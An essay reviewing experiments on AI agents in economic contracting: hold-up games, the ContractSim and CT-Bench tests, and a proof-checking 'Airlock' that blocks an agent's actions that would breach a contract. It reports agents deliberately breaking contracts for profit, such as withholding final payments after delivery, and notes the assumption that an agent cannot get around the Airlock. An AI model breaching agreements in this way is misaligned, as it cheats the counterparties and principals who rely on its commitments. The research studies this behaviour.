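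They suggest that the contract may have acted as a reference point, an idea that Oliver Hart and John Moore published in 2008. On this view, a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, even where it doesn't bind them. Once both have signed an option at 15, a seller who has adapted the unit may feel cheated by an offer of 1, and the buyer may be reluctant to make it. If an unadapted unit would fetch 1, adapting pays even when some buyers don't feel this way, as long as more than about 57% would honour the price of 15 and the rest would offer 1.

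The evidence for reference points is mixed in its details. In *To Choose or Not to Choose*, Erlei and Reinhold (2012) repeated a different experiment, on rigid and flexible contracts, and again found that contracts acted as reference points. However, their participants differed substantially from the original ones in how they shaded, or performed grudgingly after a disappointing deal. Hoppe and Schmitz say only that their own result "might be attributed" to reference points.

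The figure of 15 affected the AI agents only when the rules enforced it. Mentioning it as a common price had no effect, and neither did putting it in a contract that the buyer could escape. Nobody has tried the common-price version on people, so it is unclear whether simply hearing the number would raise human investment.

### Did the agents reason or remember?

Many economics textbooks cover the hold-up problem, so an agent could have given the right answers from memory. In the original game, a seller who had learned only that options protect investment would adapt at the right time. Yao and colleagues therefore changed the numbers so that simple rules would fail.

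In one of their cases, the seller can spend 8 to adapt a unit, which raises its value to the buyer from 14 to 42, and the buyer has an option to buy it for 10. The option price covers the cost of adapting, but the buyer would pay 10 even for an unadapted unit, so the seller earns 10 by doing nothing and 2 by adapting. None of the 48 sellers in games of this kind adapted.

In another case, the seller can pay 30 to adapt a unit, which raises its value to the buyer from 17 to 63. The buyer has an option to buy at 21, so it would buy only an adapted unit, and the seller would lose 9 on the sale. GPT refused to sign such contracts when it was the seller. Only nine games reached the decision about whether to adapt. Claude was the seller in all nine and never adapted.

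These results make it unlikely that the agents simply recalled the answer for the option that excludes renegotiation. They are weaker evidence about the renegotiable option, because theory predicts no investment there at any price, so changing the numbers could not change the answer. An agent that had learned never to invest when the buyer can renegotiate would have played the same way.

The instruction to maximise profit might also have produced the result. To check, Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, removing the instruction from half of them. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, since the question might lead them to calculate. Sellers still always adapted under the strict option and never under the renegotiable one or without a contract. But the prompts still described each agent as a firm's sales or procurement agent, and half of the prompts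 called the payoffs profits, so the agents had little reason to think that anything besides profit mattered.

The agents could also act on bargaining power when they had it. In a separate task, an AI buyer made the investment and dealt with a simple pricing program. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol invested only when they could set the price, and chose the most profitable amount in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models did much worse. When GPT-5.6 Luna set the price, it gave up an average of 89 out of an attainable 137, mostly by offering far more than the program would have accepted. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up 32. A weaker agent may therefore be generous to its partner by mistake, and that generosity may end when a more capable agent replaces it.

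The scenarios change the story, the wording and the scale of the payoffs but not the choices, so the 1,440 games are less varied than their number suggests. GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game between two agents, and Claude never played against itself. More importantly, each pair met only once. An agent that expected to deal with the same partner again might honour an option in order to protect its future profits, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Yao and colleagues expect that renegotiable contracts could regain a role in such relationships.

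### Breaking a contract when it pays

A buyer can let an option lapse without breaking the contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test of whether agents would also break their contracts. A customer and a supplier, such as a caterer, negotiate a contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over eleven weeks, alternating between payment and production. Meanwhile, prices change, ingredients spoil and some deliveries to the supplier fall short. Nothing outside the game enforces the contract.

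To test whether AI agents keep contracts, separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues gave 180 ready-made contracts to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They paired each agent with a program that kept its side of the deal until the agent broke its own. The agents broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything and had nothing left to withhold in return. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a program that complied. Among suppliers, Claude broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT in 29% and Gemini in 16%, while a program that tried to comply failed in 3%. Claude and GPT earned more than that program, but Gemini earned less.

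The agents breached contracts that were easy to keep about as often as harder ones, so difficulty doesn't explain these breaches. A preliminary, AI-assisted analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

In one game, Claude delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped. If the customer still valued the meals at more than they cost to make, a new price could have benefited both sides. But ContractSim allows no communication after signing, so they couldn't negotiate one, and Sajja and colleagues leave renegotiation to future work. Some suppliers might have renegotiated if they could. A customer that withholds the last payment is harder to excuse, because the supplier would gain nothing by accepting less.

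The agents' breach rate fell to between 3% and 13% when they were prompted not to break the contract first, or were given reasons to comply, such as future dealings with the same partner. They also earned less under these prompts.

The agents wrote contracts that made little provision for surprises. They reached 159 agreements in 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts failed to benefit both sides. Without prompting, the agents didn't add clauses for handling a shortfall, such as a smaller payment or a later delivery. Prompting produced more of these clauses but hardly improved the chances that the parties could carry out the contract.

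### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Contracts can still help agents that would otherwise go back on their promises. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* using CT-Bench, a game in which two players cross a board of sixteen squares. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour, and one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left; otherwise it gets nothing.

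In the main version, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's moves, but can't swap chips, and may break the promise when the time comes. Six models, older or smaller than the ones in the hold-up game, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without a contract, an average of 32% of the promised payments were never made. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, although some players missed payments because they had run out of chips.

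Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program transferred the agreed chips, and a player who didn't have enough scored zero. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate AI model judged whether the contract covered each move.

| | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
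| No contract | 77% | 60% |
| Contract as a program | 89% | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 75% | 57% |

The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its mistakes don't explain the poor results in ordinary language. The difference between the two kinds of contract was clearest on boards where each player needed two chips from the other. Both kinds covered about 2.6 of the four transfers, so the players had to agree on the rest during the game. They accepted an average of 1.4 further deals per game when the contract was a program, but only 0.7 when it was in ordinary language. The players often cited the contract as a reason not to trade, even though it wasn't enough to get them both to the goal.

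The agents treated an incomplete contract as complete, so they missed a chance to add to their agreement in a way that could have benefited both. This is a different failure from withholding a last payment.

CT-Bench also shows how agents use their outside options. On 40 of the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't. Contracts written as programs raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's, although Nash's theory predicts that the stronger player would profit from its advantage. Almost half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares.

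The stronger player did better when the two bargained over points instead of squares, especially if it knew how much the other needed it. Nash assumed that bargainers are fully informed, and information made a large difference for these agents. In a further test with GPT-4.1, the stronger player gained a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and routes, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Wyse and colleagues, too, leave renegotiation to later work.

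### Checking each action before it runs

In the hold-up game, the strict option worked because the rules of the experiment made a later sale impossible. Outside an experiment, something has to enforce that restriction. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system that blocks a breach before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

The parties write their contract in a formal language, with clauses that must always hold and a goal that completes the job. The agent doing the work then runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract provides. Before each use of a tool, the agent must submit a mathematical proof that the action will keep every clause true, whatever happens in response. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Because a proof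 is easy to check even though it may be hard to find, the part that everybody has to trust can be small.

In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The clauses limit spending to 2,000 euros, require hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allow the passport to go only to the consulate. An AI model that both sides chose at signing supplies the ratings. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same result. Once the agent has booked suitable hotels and obtained the visa, it proves that the job is complete, and the Airlock releases a 300-euro fee, which the family can't withhold.

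Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout for any agent, including a malicious one. Their proof doesn't depend on the agent's motives, but it has other assumptions:

- The proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly.
- The agent can't get around the Airlock.
- The descriptions of the tools match what the tools really do.

The guarantee also covers only the contract's written terms. If the chosen model rates a terrible hotel an 8, the Airlock will allow the booking. Writing down what the parties want is still difficult. So far, the system covers only one agent under one contract.

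A system like this could stop the customer in ContractSim from keeping the last payment, since the Airlock would already hold the money. It might also help with hold-up. In the theory, a court can't verify whether the seller adapted the unit. The parties could instead appoint an AI model to inspect it and have the Airlock pay 15 if it passes, though this would be only as reliable as the inspection.

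Preventing renegotiation altogether is harder. The Airlock controls the agent inside it but not the firms that signed the contract. If a buyer let its option lapse, the firms could still agree on a new sale outside the Airlock, unless the Airlock also held the unit and never released it. Both firms would prefer a sale to leaving the unit unused, so they would have reason to avoid giving the Airlock that power or to find a way around it.

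### Founding agents and merged agents

Founding agents that behaved like Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in the hold-up game would not hand over resources in return for terms that the other side could reopen. They would have to settle the successor's program first or merge in protected instalments. Some customers kept the last payment, which suggests that the founding agents should not rely on goodwill for the final instalment.

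Such predictions are fragile because the agents' behavior depended on the situation and their instructions. Adding a few sentences about compliance greatly reduced breaches in ContractSim, though removing a sentence about profit made no difference in the hold-up game. Founding agents might also have long histories with each other or be able to inspect each other's code, and none of these experiments included either condition.

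The results don't apply to a merged agent, because everything the agents did to exploit each other required two parties with separate payoffs. Suppose a single agent controlled both the buyer and the seller in the hold-up game and gave their profits equal weight. Adapting the unit would raise their total profit from 10 to 14, while the price would only move money between the two accounts. The agent should therefore adapt the unit under all five sets of terms, including the renegotiable option, under which none of the separate agents adapted it.

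Researchers could easily simulate a merged agent by telling one model to maximise a weighted total of the original agents' utilities. But they would learn only whether the model follows the instruction, which its user could replace at any time. A merged agent's weights are supposed to last after the agents that chose them are gone, and no experiment on present systems has tested whether a goal can last in that way.
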